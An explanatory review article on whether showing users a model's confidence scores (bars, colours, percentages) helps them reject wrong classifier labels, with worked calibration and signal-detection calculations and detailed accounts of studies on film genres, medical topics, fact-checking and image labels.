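# How displaying a model's confidence affects human judgement of its outputs

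## What a confidence display shows and how its effect on judgement is measured

A confidence display shows users a model's confidence score, which estimates how likely an output is to be correct. For example, a bird-identification app might print a percentage beside each species, and a film catalogue might put a bar next to each genre. Designers hope these displays will help people keep the good outputs and reject the bad ones. Researchers have tested whether this happens in tasks involving photographs, films, fingerprints, medical images and computer code.

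A confidence score can lead people to recheck a photograph when the model's species label is marked 32%, but it can also mislead them into believing a wrong label marked 94%. Most of the experiments concern classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories. The categories a classifier proposes for an item are its candidate labels, and a candidate label is weakly supported when its score is low or the item contains little evidence for it. The practical question is whether displaying confidence helps people reject weakly supported labels.

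### From an input to a score

A classifier for bird photographs turns the pixels into one raw number per species, and a larger number means more evidence for that species. If each photograph has exactly one right answer, the task is a single-label task. The softmax function then turns the raw numbers *a* into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{e^{a_1} + e^{a_2} + \dots + e^{a_K}}$$

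Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the softmax function as the typical source of a network's confidence, which is the largest of the resulting scores. In an invented example, a sharp photograph produces raw numbers of 2.0 for robin, 1.0 for redstart, 0.5 for bluethroat and −1.0 for nightingale. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, about 12.12, gives scores of 61%, 22%, 14% and 3%. A blurred photograph might produce raw numbers of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which give scores of 32%, 26%, 23% and 19%.

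Nightingale at 3% is unlikely to mislead anyone. Robin at 32% is more troublesome because it is at the top of the list, and an interface that prints only the top label shows "robin" both times. Softmax also has no output for "none of these". It uses only the differences between the raw numbers, so it still divides 100% among the four birds when the photograph shows a teapot.

A film, by contrast, can be both a drama and a thriller. In a multi-label task like this, each label gets its own score, commonly from the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−a), and the system assigns every label whose score passes a threshold such as 0.5. Suppose a film scores 0.90 for drama, 0.57 for thriller, 0.52 for romance and 0.18 for comedy. These scores can add up to more than 1 because each label is scored separately. The catalogue lists drama, thriller and romance in the same type, although thriller and romance only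 narrowly passed the threshold. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, we should expect about one of the three listed genres to be wrong (0.10 + 0.43 + 0.48 = 1.01).

### Calibration

That "if" is what calibration is about. A model is calibrated when its scores match outcomes: of the outputs that it scores at 80%, about 80% are correct. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

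No finite sample can test this at every value of p, so researchers sort the outputs into ranges of score and compare the average score in each range with the share of outputs that were correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which weights the gap in each range by the number of outputs there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_m - \text{average score}_m\bigr|$$

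Here is an invented sample of 20 outputs.

| Range of score | Outputs | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The error is (10/20 × 0.15) + (6/20 × 0.20) + (4/20 × 0.20) = 0.175. Scores in the upper two ranges run too high and scores in the lowest run too low. The formula ignores direction, so the two kinds of mistake add up instead of cancelling. (With only four to ten outputs in a range, chance alone could produce gaps of this size. Real estimates need far more data.)

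Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network of the time was more accurate than an older 5-layer one. Its confidence scores were well above its accuracy, though, while the older network's scores closely matched its accuracy. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of image classifier are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

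Researchers normally compute calibration error for the top label only, as *ESD* (2023), a paper on training networks to be calibrated, points out. A low error therefore doesn't show that the scores of lower-ranked labels, such as the 14% beside bluethroat, are reliable. Many weakly supported labels are among those lower-ranked ones. *Confident AI* (2022) argues that the measurement should ideally cover the scores of all the classes.

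A confidence display can help people reject wrong labels only if the scores differ between right and wrong labels, and calibration alone does not guarantee that. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a model that outputs the overall frequency of each class for every item and has zero calibration error. If each film in a catalogue has one genre and a fifth of the films are comedies, this model gives every film a 20% chance of being a comedy. That is correct on average but useless to anyone trying to pick out the comedies.

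### What each form of display keeps

Between the score and the user stands the display, and most displays throw part of the score away.

| Display | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Which label scored higher | How far apart the scores are, and whether any of them is high |
| Number | The score, up to rounding | Almost nothing, but the reader must know what 61% refers to |
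| Bar | The rough size of each score and of the gaps | Exact values |
| Colour | A few steps from low to high | Differences within a step |
| Size of type | Rank and a rough sense of the gaps | Exact values; a long word also looks bigger than a short one |
| Highlighting | Which side of a cut-off the score falls on | The distance from the cut-off |
| Words ("probably") | A broad band | Everything within the band, and readers disagree about where it lies |

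A ranked list of labels doesn't show how confident the model is. The two bird photographs produce the same list, from robin to nightingale, though the top label has 61% in one and 32% in the other. A list cut off after a fixed number of labels has the same defect. A prediction set varies in length so that it contains the true label at a chosen rate, so it at least grows when the model has little evidence. *Confident AI* notes that rescaling softmax scores can improve calibration considerably without changing their ranking, so a user who sees only the ranking doesn't benefit from the improvement.

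A designer can translate a confidence score into a word such as "likely" by a fixed rule, but a chatbot's "I think" need not come from any score. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of recorded chatbot conversations, Biswas and Lin (2026) treat hedging language as a way of communicating, distinct from calibration.

### Counting what people do

Most of these experiments borrow their design from research on human advice, with a person as the judge and the model as the adviser. In the sequential version, the person answers first, then sees the model's output and may revise. In the concurrent version, the person sees the output from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used the sequential version and only four used the concurrent one, with some studies using both. The concurrent version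 is probably closer to how people use these systems in daily life, but it leaves no record of what the person would have answered alone.

In a hypothetical example, a participant labels 100 photographs, and the model is right on 80. Her first answer matches the model's on 60 (55 where the model is right and 5 where it is wrong), and she keeps all 60 answers. She disagrees with the model on the other 40. The model is right on 25 of these, and she switches to its answer on 10. On the remaining 15, she is right and the model is wrong, and she switches on 3.

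| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 77 of 100 | 77% |
| Agreement with the model | 73 of 100 | 73% |
| Acceptance of correct labels | 65 of 80 | 81% |
| Over-reliance (accepting wrong labels) | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Under-reliance (rejecting correct labels) | 15 of 80 | 19% |
| Switching, where she first disagreed | 13 of 40 | 33% |

The advice raised her accuracy from 70% to 77%, but she would have reached 80% by copying the model every time. Accuracy was the most common measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis, used in 16 studies. Accuracy alone doesn't show where the errors come from. Agreement and switching are measured without regard to whether the model was right.

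Researchers measure over-reliance in two ways. The broad measure is the share of the model's wrong labels that a person ends up accepting, which in this example is 8 of 20, or 40%. The narrow measure, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out, counts only cases in which the person was right at first and then switched to the model's wrong answer. Here that is 3 of 15, or 20%. Most of the difference comes from five labels on which the participant had made the model's mistake on her own. The broad measure includes these labels, so it cannot separate shared error from the model's influence, but excluding them leaves out wrong labels that she failed to catch.

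*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two ratios for the narrow approach. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct (10 of 25 cases, or 40%). Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong (12 of 15 cases, or 80%). A helpful display would raise both ratios.

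These measures assume a discrete output and a known right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, object that tasks done with large language models often have neither. A user may keep one paragraph of an answer and drop another over several rounds of conversation, and a request for career advice may have no right answer. They suggest instead measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final version, or whether the user reached their goal. The older measures still work well for labels on photographs and films.

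### Trust and reliance

Experimenters measure trust, which is an attitude, by questionnaire. For instance, they ask people how far they agree with "I trust the model's prediction for this person" on a scale from 1 to 7. They measure reliance, which is a behaviour, by what people do with the output, although some also ask people about their reliance.

Trust and reliance can easily differ. Someone who knows nothing about birds may follow a bird identification app they barely trust, because they have no other guide. Someone who knows birds well may agree with the app on every photograph without having used it. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 people to predict, with a model's help, whether individuals earned more than 100,000 dollars a year, and to rate their trust and reliance in each trial. In trials where participants switched to the model's answer, reliance ratings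 were about 33% higher than in other trials, but trust ratings were only about 5.5% higher. In 29% of the trials where person and model agreed, participants rated their reliance below 3 out of 7. The comparison of trust and reliance is descriptive, with no statistical test, and both ratings are self-reported. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the practice of treating switching as a measure of trust.

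Overtrust is trusting a system more than its accuracy on the case warrants. Experimenters usually infer it from over-reliance, but the inference is weak because a person in a hurry can accept a wrong label without trusting it much. Questionnaires don't solve this problem, because a high trust rating may be reasonable if the model is good, and the rating doesn't show which outputs the person would reject.

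### Better judgement or just fewer acceptances

Suppose a display makes people accept fewer wrong labels. They may have become better at spotting wrong labels, or they may have become warier of all labels. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people tell signals from noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check a system's outputs for errors. Sensitivity is

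$$d' = z(\text{rate of accepting correct labels}) - z(\text{rate of accepting wrong labels})$$

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.16) is about −0.99. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell right from wrong, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, and larger values mean that the distinction is easier. A companion number, the bias c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is negative for people who tend to accept and positive for people who tend to reject.

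Take three invented conditions.

| Condition | Accepts correct labels | Accepts wrong labels | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the labels are correct | Accuracy if 80% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 | 67% | 77% |
| Display A | 50% | 16% | 0.99 | +0.50 | 67% | 57% |
| Display B | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

Without a display, d′ is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99. With Display A it is 0 − (−0.99), which is also 0.99, so people are no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. They are only less willing to accept any label. Acceptance of wrong labels (over-reliance) drops from 50% to 16%, but rejection of correct labels (under-reliance) rises from 16% to 50%. If the model is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy falls by 20 points. An experiment that reported only over-reliance would make Display A look like an improvement. A display could have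 this effect by showing low percentages beside correct and wrong labels alike. Display B improves people's judgement, because it reduces over-reliance by the same amount without making them reject more correct labels.

The formula assumes that the evidence a person perceives is equally spread for correct and wrong labels. Where that assumption fails, a change in wariness alone can shift d′ a little. The formula also fails at rates of 0 and 1, where z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so that accepting none of ten wrong labels counts as 0.5/11, or about 4.5%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study on a different subject. Because d′ also includes what people already know, an ornithologist will score high with no display. The effect of a display is therefore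 the difference in d′ between people who saw it and comparable people who did not.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from identifying skin cancer to detecting fake videos, and looked at the cases where a person and an AI system initially disagreed. Only some of the advice included a confidence indication or a probability. People adopted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. Putting those pooled rates into the formulas gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people were reluctant to switch and only slightly more willing when the advice was right. The data do not isolate the effect of the confidence displays. The review by Raees and Papangelis cites only one study of showing a model's uncertainty, and lists the effect on appropriate reliance as none.

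## Confidence bars on film genres and medical topics

Search systems often let people filter results by topic or genre. In large collections, a classifier assigns these labels because labelling by hand would take too long. Some labels are hard to interpret. For example, Microsoft Academic, a search engine for research papers, attached the topic "Interface (Java)" to papers returned for the query "document classification interface". A reader couldn't tell whether these papers used the Java programming language or whether the classifier had picked the wrong kind of interface. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) start from this example in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, then test, on films, whether confidence bars and highlighted sentences help people catch such mistakes.

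### Forty plots and four interfaces

Qu and colleagues took 24,346 plot summaries from Wikipedia and trained 16 classifiers, one per genre. Each used logistic regression, which gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the plot and turns the total into a score with the sigmoid function. The system assigned a film every genre that scored above 50%. Such models were simple even in 2021, but Qu and colleagues describe the scores as well calibrated, which makes the experiment a fairer test of the display than it would be with unreliable scores.

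The classifiers did worst on World Cinema, Fantasy, Mystery and Period Piece, with F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.44. The other 12 genres scored between 0.51 and 0.75. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true labels that the classifier finds.

The participants were 200 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The researchers reposted the jobs of 20 of the original workers, who had spent a median of 12 seconds or less per film. Each participant read 40 film plots in four blocks of ten, with a different interface for each block. Every film had two or three assigned genres, and participants judged whether all of them were correct. In each block, five films had only correct genres and five had at least one wrong genre. Participants knew that the system made mistakes, but not how many. Four people judged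 each set of 40 films in the same order but used the interfaces in different orders, so every film appeared once under each interface.

In the baseline interface, participants saw only the plot and the assigned genres. The bars interface added a coloured bar from 0% to 100% for each genre, with the exact score inside it. A short video explained that a value near 100% meant the system was highly confident that the film belonged to the genre, and a value near 50% meant it was unsure. In the highlighting interface, participants could instead click on a genre to colour the sentences that the classifier associated with it. The fourth interface had both aids.

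To choose the colours, the software ran the genre's classifier on each sentence alone and rescaled the result:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\max(0,\; P(\text{genre} \mid \text{sentence}) - 0.5)}{0.5}$$

A sentence that scores 95% on its own gets an influence of 0.9 and the strongest of five colour levels. A sentence that scores 60% gets 0.2, which falls in the band marked "not influential".

### How many wrong films people accepted

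Participants leaned heavily towards agreeing. They accepted between 70% and 74% of the films under every interface, although only half deserved it.

Qu and colleagues report accuracy, agreement and the share of correctly labelled films that participants accepted. They don't report the share of wrongly labelled films that participants accepted, which is the over-reliance rate, but it follows from the other numbers. Half the films in each block had a wrong genre, so the agreement rate is the average of the two acceptance rates, and

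$$\text{wrong films accepted} = 2 \times \text{agreement} - \text{correct films accepted}$$

With no aid, that is 2 × 73.3 − 81.0 = 65.6%. The two acceptance rates then give the sensitivity d′.

| | No aid | Bars | Highlighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.7% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Agreement | 73.3% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Correct films accepted | 81.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
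| Wrong films accepted (derived) | about 66% | about 67% | about 59% | about 59% |
| d′ (derived) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The last two rows are calculated from rates pooled over all participants. They have no significance tests, and a d′ from pooled rates only roughly indicates how well a typical individual did.

Bars alone did not change accuracy, which stayed at 57.7%, and participants accepted about two-thirds of the wrong films with or without them. Qu and colleagues also computed a normalized accuracy, which adjusts for difficult films by placing each person's result between the worst and the best of the four people who judged the same block. It was slightly lower with bars than with no aid (43.1% against 45.5%), but the difference was not significant. They write in their abstract that both features had a positive impact on performance, but for the bars this holds only when participants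 also had highlighting.

Highlighting did more. Acceptance of wrong films fell from about 66% to 59% while acceptance of correct films hardly moved, which looks like better judgement and not just wariness. Even so, highlighting alone didn't raise accuracy significantly. Only the combination beat the baseline, and it also beat highlighting alone on normalized accuracy. (Qu and colleagues write that this was the only measure on which it did so, but their chart also marks the difference in plain accuracy as significant.)

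Going by the derived rates, adding bars to the highlighting didn't lead people to reject more wrong films. Participants accepted about 59% of them with or without the bars. The gain came from the correct films, where acceptance rose from 80.0% to 83.1%. Perhaps a long bar reassured people who had found only thin evidence in the coloured sentences. This is a guess, since the interface had no significant effect on acceptance of correct films. But the 62.2% gives designers little reason to expect that bars will help people reject weakly supported labels.

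Qu and colleagues conclude that, in the best case, participants "still accepted about 40% false positives". The 40% is the share of accepted films that were wrong when participants had both aids (59.7% were correct). The over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong films that participants accepted, was about 59%. In a block with five wrong films, the average participant caught two with both aids and 1.7 with no aid.

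Qu and colleagues also write that the two features helped people outperform the system, but they had chosen the films so that the system was right exactly half the time, which is the accuracy expected from tossing a coin.

Participants liked the bars even though the bars did not make them better at spotting wrong genres. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the understandability of the system's predictions 4.78 with bars and 3.92 without. They rated the increase in their confidence 5.01 with bars and 3.98 without. They also found the task easier with bars.

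### What the bars left to the reader

One reason for the failure may be that participants had to judge whether *all* the genres were right, while the interface gave each genre a separate score. The film mentioned earlier scored 90% for drama, 57% for thriller and 52% for romance. If the three labels are right or wrong independently of one another, the chance that all three are right is 0.90 × 0.57 × 0.52, or about 27%. The sensible answer is therefore to disagree, even though all three bars are more than half full. Under the same assumption, even two labels at 70% have only a 49% chance of both being right.

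Multiplying the scores gives only a rough estimate of the chance that every label is right, because genres aren't really independent. But that chance can't be higher than the lowest score, so judging each film by its shortest bar would have been a decent rule for participants. Qu and colleagues don't report whether anyone did this.

The scale of the bars made the problem worse. The system assigned only genres that scored above 50%, so an assigned genre's bar was always more than half full, however weak the evidence. The highlighting used a different scale, with 50% as its zero point. When both aids were on the screen, a genre that scored 60% had a bar 60% full, while a sentence that scored 60% counted as "not influential". Nobody tested whether this confused people. An easy experiment would be to draw the bars on the same scale as the highlighting, so that a score of 60% filled only a fifth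 of the bar.

### Where the checking went

The bars did change what people looked at. Participants kept the highlighting switched on for about 61% of the time when they had no bars and 62% when they had them. Qu and colleagues measured how each participant divided that time among a film's genres and summarized the split by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log p_g$$

Here *p* is the share of highlighting time that went to genre *g*. Entropy is zero if a participant highlights only one genre and highest if all genres get equal time. Average entropy was 0.894 with highlighting alone and 0.834 with the bars added, a significant difference (p < 0.001). Participants who could see the scores concentrated their checking on particular genres.

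The shift was modest. For a film with two genres, and with logarithms to base 2, it would be equivalent to moving from a 69:31 split to about 73:27. This is only a rough guide to its size, because some films had three genres and Qu and colleagues don't give the base. Entropy also doesn't show *which* genres got the extra attention. It would fall by the same amount whether people checked the genre with the shortest bar, as a designer would hope, or looked for confirmation of the genre with the longest.

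Once a participant checked a genre, the highlighted sentences could reveal the mistake. In one film wrongly labelled Crime, the system highlighted a sentence that introduced a character as an insurance agent in Los Angeles. Qu and colleagues suspect that the word "agent" caused the error. A person can see this at a glance, whereas a bar at, say, 64% would only have shown that the label might be wrong. This would explain why highlighting helped people reject wrongly labelled films and bars didn't.

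The genres that participants found hardest were mostly the hardest for the classifiers too. Here is participants' accuracy on films labelled with at least one of the four hardest genres.

| Genre | No aid | Bars | Highlighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Film | 44.3% | 47.5% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| Fantasy | 41.1% | 44.4% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| Period Piece | 38.1% | 41.6% | 51.1% | 51.9% |
| Mystery | 34.9% | 37.3% | 40.6% | 45.3% |

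Most of these figures are below 50%, the score expected from guessing. This is probably because correctly and incorrectly classified films were evenly balanced within each block but not within each genre, so people who tend to agree with the classifier would do badly on genres where it is often wrong. For example, if only a quarter of the films with a Mystery label had all their genres right, someone who accepts 81% of correct classifications and 66% of wrong ones would score about 46% on those films.

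Bars alone raised accuracy by two to four points in all four genres, while accuracy on films without these genres fell by a fraction of a point. The bars may therefore have helped a little with weakly supported labels, but the evidence is thin. Qu and colleagues tested whether the interfaces differed in how much they helped on each of the 16 genres, and found a significant difference only for Period Piece (p < 0.05). With 16 tests at that level, chance would produce about one such result. Most of the improvement on Period Piece also came from highlighting, which raised accuracy by 13 points. Qu and colleagues suggest that the coloured sentences taught people what the genre meant.

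### The same aids on medical articles

For *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) brought 30 people into a laboratory and interviewed them after the task, because logs of clicks and mouse movements don't show why someone accepted a wrong label. The participants had completed or were pursuing a graduate degree in a scientific or technical field, though only eight had a background in biomedical science.

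Each participant read the titles and abstracts of 24 articles from PubMed, the American database of medical research. Experts had assigned each article a subject, such as COVID-19, and a classifier had added one topic, such as mortality or surgery. Participants judged whether the topic was right, and because each article had only one, they didn't have to combine several scores. They judged 12 articles with no aids and 12 with both a confidence bar and sentence highlighting. Six of the topics in each set were wrong. Participants never saw the bars without highlighting, so the results don't show how much each aid contributed.

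| | No aids | Bar and highlighting | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 63.1% | No |
| Correct topics accepted | 68.3% | 71.7% | No |
| Wrong topics accepted (derived) | 48.3% | 45.5% | Not tested |
| d′ (derived) | 0.52 | 0.69 | Not tested |
| Self-rated confidence (1 to 7) | 3.70 | 5.17 | Yes |
| Understandability of predictions (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 5.33 | Yes |
| Time per article | 105 seconds | 120 seconds | Yes |

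The medical experiment was too small to show that the aids don't work. It had only 360 judgements per condition, compared with 2,000 in the film experiment. Assuming the judgements are independent, its 3.1-point accuracy gain has a margin of error of about seven points either way. That range includes the 4.5-point gain from both aids on films, so the two experiments agree better than their significance tests suggest.

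The jump in self-rated confidence is much clearer. Participants gained about a point and a half on a seven-point scale, for an improvement in accuracy too small to distinguish from chance. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, found something similar when 124 people sorted news articles into left, centre and right. Participants first answered alone and then saw a label from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with an explanation. They became more confident whether or not the model's label matched the reference. (The reference labels described the publisher and not the individual article, so a mismatch wasn't always a mistake.)

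A display can also help people who don't find it helpful. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024), a later study from Qu's group, concerns words that a classifier links to a surprising sentiment. Participants made more correct judgements when they saw the distribution of labels, but they didn't find it understandable, helpful or trustworthy. They liked it better when it came with concrete examples. Questionnaires are evidently a poor way to choose between displays if the aim is to catch errors.

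### How people read the percentages

The interviews in the medical study bring out several ways in which a confidence score goes astray between the screen and the decision.

The plainest mistake was misreading a score near 50%. The introductory video had explained that such a score meant the system was highly unsure, but some participants took it to mean "somewhat confident". They therefore treated the least informative score on the scale as mild support for the label. In three cases, participants who had already decided to reject a topic didn't feel that a score near 50% supported their decision, though it should at least have removed any reason to defer to the system.

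The mistake is understandable, because half usually means a middling amount, as with half marks or a half-full tank. The system also never assigned a topic with less than 50% confidence, so participants saw no lower scores that could show them where "unsure" lay on the scale. Eight participants said they struggled to interpret the scores. One could see that 95% was more persuasive than 60% but had no idea what a difference of one percentage point meant.

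Other participants made nearly the opposite error. Two rejected correct topics only because the score was close to 60%. The display caused this under-reliance, but it is less clear that their rule was a bad one. Half the topics in the experiment were wrong, and if wrong topics cluster among the low scores, someone who rejects everything near 60% will lose some correct topics but still judge more topics correctly overall. Qu and colleagues asked about selected examples of right and wrong decisions, so the interviews can't show how often the rule led to the right decision.

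Some participants agreed with wrong topics when they saw a high score and relevant words in the highlighted sentences, without checking what the sentences were about. For example, an abstract may mention a topic only as something for future research. The classifier still counts the word, and participants who looked only for the word made the same mistake. The highlighting was not an independent check on the score, because both came from the same classifier.

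Evidence against a label was hard to find in any condition. Participants felt sure about disagreeing only when they could see how the system had gone wrong. One rejected the topic of surgery for a COVID-19 article after discovering that it was about teaching surgeons online. But most weakly supported labels can't be refuted this way, because the article merely lacks words that would support the topic, and highlighting can't show missing words. Eighteen of the 30 participants complained that they got almost no help with borderline articles, which had scores near 50% and few coloured sentences. Qu and colleagues propose an interface that lists the expected words an article lacks.

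Twenty-one participants also used the scores to form a first guess about an article, and several decided on that basis whether to read closely or skim. A low score led some people to spend more time on the abstract, which probably explains part of the extra 15 seconds per article. But two people ignored the highlighting when the score was low, because they thought a system with low confidence didn't deserve their attention. Low scores can therefore lead people to ignore evidence just when they need it. This behaviour would not have shown up in the film experiment's entropy figures.

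The scores were also too high on average in the experiment, though no participant could have noticed. Every score was above 50%, but exactly half the topics were right. The classifiers' scores were probably too high outside the experiment as well, because Qu and colleagues had trained them on equal numbers of articles with and without each topic, and most topics are rarer than that. If one article in ten concerns a topic, a score of 60% from a classifier trained this way corresponds to a real chance of about 14%. The participants who treated 60% as a warning may have been closer to the truth than the video was.

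### Later tests of scores and evidence

No direct replication of either experiment appears to exist. The closest later test, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model in place of word weights. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Its confidence score was the share of repeated runs that reached the same verdict, and these scores were fairly well calibrated.

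Ten separate groups, with about 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence (62% or less). About 60% of its verdicts on these sentences were right.

People who saw only the search results and quotations, with no verdict, were 79.3% accurate when the fact-checker was right, against 71.3% for people with no help. When it was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate against 61.5%, a difference well within chance. People who saw the verdict with its confidence score did significantly worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong (p = 0.042). The score appeared as a word and a percentage, such as "low (65%)", and a label of "low" evidently didn't stop people from following a wrong verdict.

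This doesn't prove that the score itself made people do worse. People who saw only the verdict also did worse when it was wrong, though not significantly, and Jain and colleagues don't report a test comparing the two groups directly. With the written reasoning added, people did best when the verdict was correct (84% with the score and 86% without it) and worst when it was wrong.

Together with the film experiment, this result makes a fairly good case for showing people evidence rather than confidence scores. The studies used different kinds of evidence, though. Qu's highlighting shows the words that the classifier relied on, including irrelevant ones, while the quotations in the DeepMind study brought in outside information. The quality of the evidence also matters. *HoT* (2025), a study of highlighted facts in language models' answers, cites earlier work by Ramírez and colleagues in which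 poor highlights made people less accurate at classification.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared raw evidence with explanations arguing for an answer, without showing confidence scores. In the study, 162 people judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about animal conservation, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from a language model instructed to justify the answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, respectively), but acceptance rates did (71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%).

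A calculation similar to the one for the films shows that people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers with the full article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation, while d′ was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups. The explanation seems to have made people much more willing to accept answers without much changing their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. Highlighting on films, by contrast, raised d′ and slightly reduced the tendency to agree.

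*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 test questions on which a model had low confidence. People who saw the model's top two answers gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. As with the quotations in the DeepMind study, the answers helped mostly where the model was right, with no sign of harm where it was wrong.

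These benefits can disappear as raters gain practice. Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, whose unaided accuracy over the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer helped them. The full output, with verdict and confidence score, now made them significantly less accurate than raters working alone.

Jain and colleagues found the confidence scores more useful for deciding which sentences people should check. They accepted the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise took a majority vote of human raters. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. It reached 91.3% when the raters also had the search results and quotations.

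## Colour, bars, numbers and size on image labels

In the film experiment, participants had to combine the scores of two or three genres before they could judge a film. A photograph of a single animal or object is simpler, because only one of its candidate labels can be right. The classifier divides 100% among the labels, and a display can show that division. Researchers have tried shades of green, bars, percentages and traffic-light colours. Most of them used image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2014, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the way people react to a percentage has probably changed less.

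### Sixteen labels in shades of green

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to classify 192 photographs each into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and knife. The photographs had eight levels of visual noise, from none to heavy. For each one, participants chose a category on their own, saw a classifier's advice, gave a final answer and then saw the correct answer.

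Sixty-six participants saw the advice as a grid of all 16 labels, shaded from white (no confidence) to dark green (extreme confidence), with a colour key underneath. The other 69 saw only the classifier's top label, in the same shade of green regardless of its score.

The researchers also varied the classifier, using three versions of VGG-19, an image network from 2014. They left one version unchanged, trained another briefly on noisy photographs and trained the third on them for much longer. The weakest version was much less accurate than unaided people, the middle one was about as accurate and the strongest was more accurate. Each participant worked with one classifier and one kind of display throughout.

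| Effect of shading on the odds of | Weakest classifier | Middle classifier | Strongest classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| a correct final answer | −23% | no significant change | +14% |
| switching from the first answer | +56% | +41% | −30% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these figures look larger than the changes in accuracy behind them. If 70% of final answers were correct without shading, a 23% drop in the odds would bring that down to 64%, and a 14% rise would take it to 73%. If people switched on 20% of photographs without shading, the changes in the bottom row would mean 28% with the weakest classifier and 15% with the strongest. (The confidence intervals for the two decreases make more sense if 23% and 30% are the amounts by which the odds were higher *without* shading. The decreases would then be about 19% and 23%.)

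With the weakest classifier, shading led people to change their answers more often and to end up right less often. Average accuracy still rose from first to final answers with every classifier and both displays, so shading reduced the benefit of the weakest classifier's advice but did not eliminate it.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration explains the result for the weakest classifier. It had the largest calibration error, so its high-confidence labels, shown in dark green, may often have been wrong. But the classifiers differed in both accuracy and calibration, and separating their effects would take an experiment that varies only calibration. For the strongest classifier, they suggest that people who saw no scores relied on their general impression of its accuracy and followed it even when they were sure of their own answer. A pale top label would have given them a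 reason to keep that answer.

I would be tempted by neither explanation without a larger sample.

The interval around the 14% gain runs from 2% to 28%, about as narrow as it would be if all 7,900 judgements were independent. But they came from 41 people, 20 with shading and 21 without, and people differ in how well they make out noisy photographs. A few sharp-eyed participants in one group could produce a gain of this size.

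A bigger problem is that the two groups differed in how many labels they saw, as well as in whether they saw colour. Suppose a participant thinks a noisy photograph shows a dog, and the classifier gives bear 45%, dog 40% and elephant 15%. With shading, the participant sees that bear scored only slightly higher than dog, and may well stay with dog. Without shading, the participant sees only "bear", and doesn't learn that its score is low or that dog was a close second. Isolating the effect of colour would require showing the comparison group the same candidate labels without shading.

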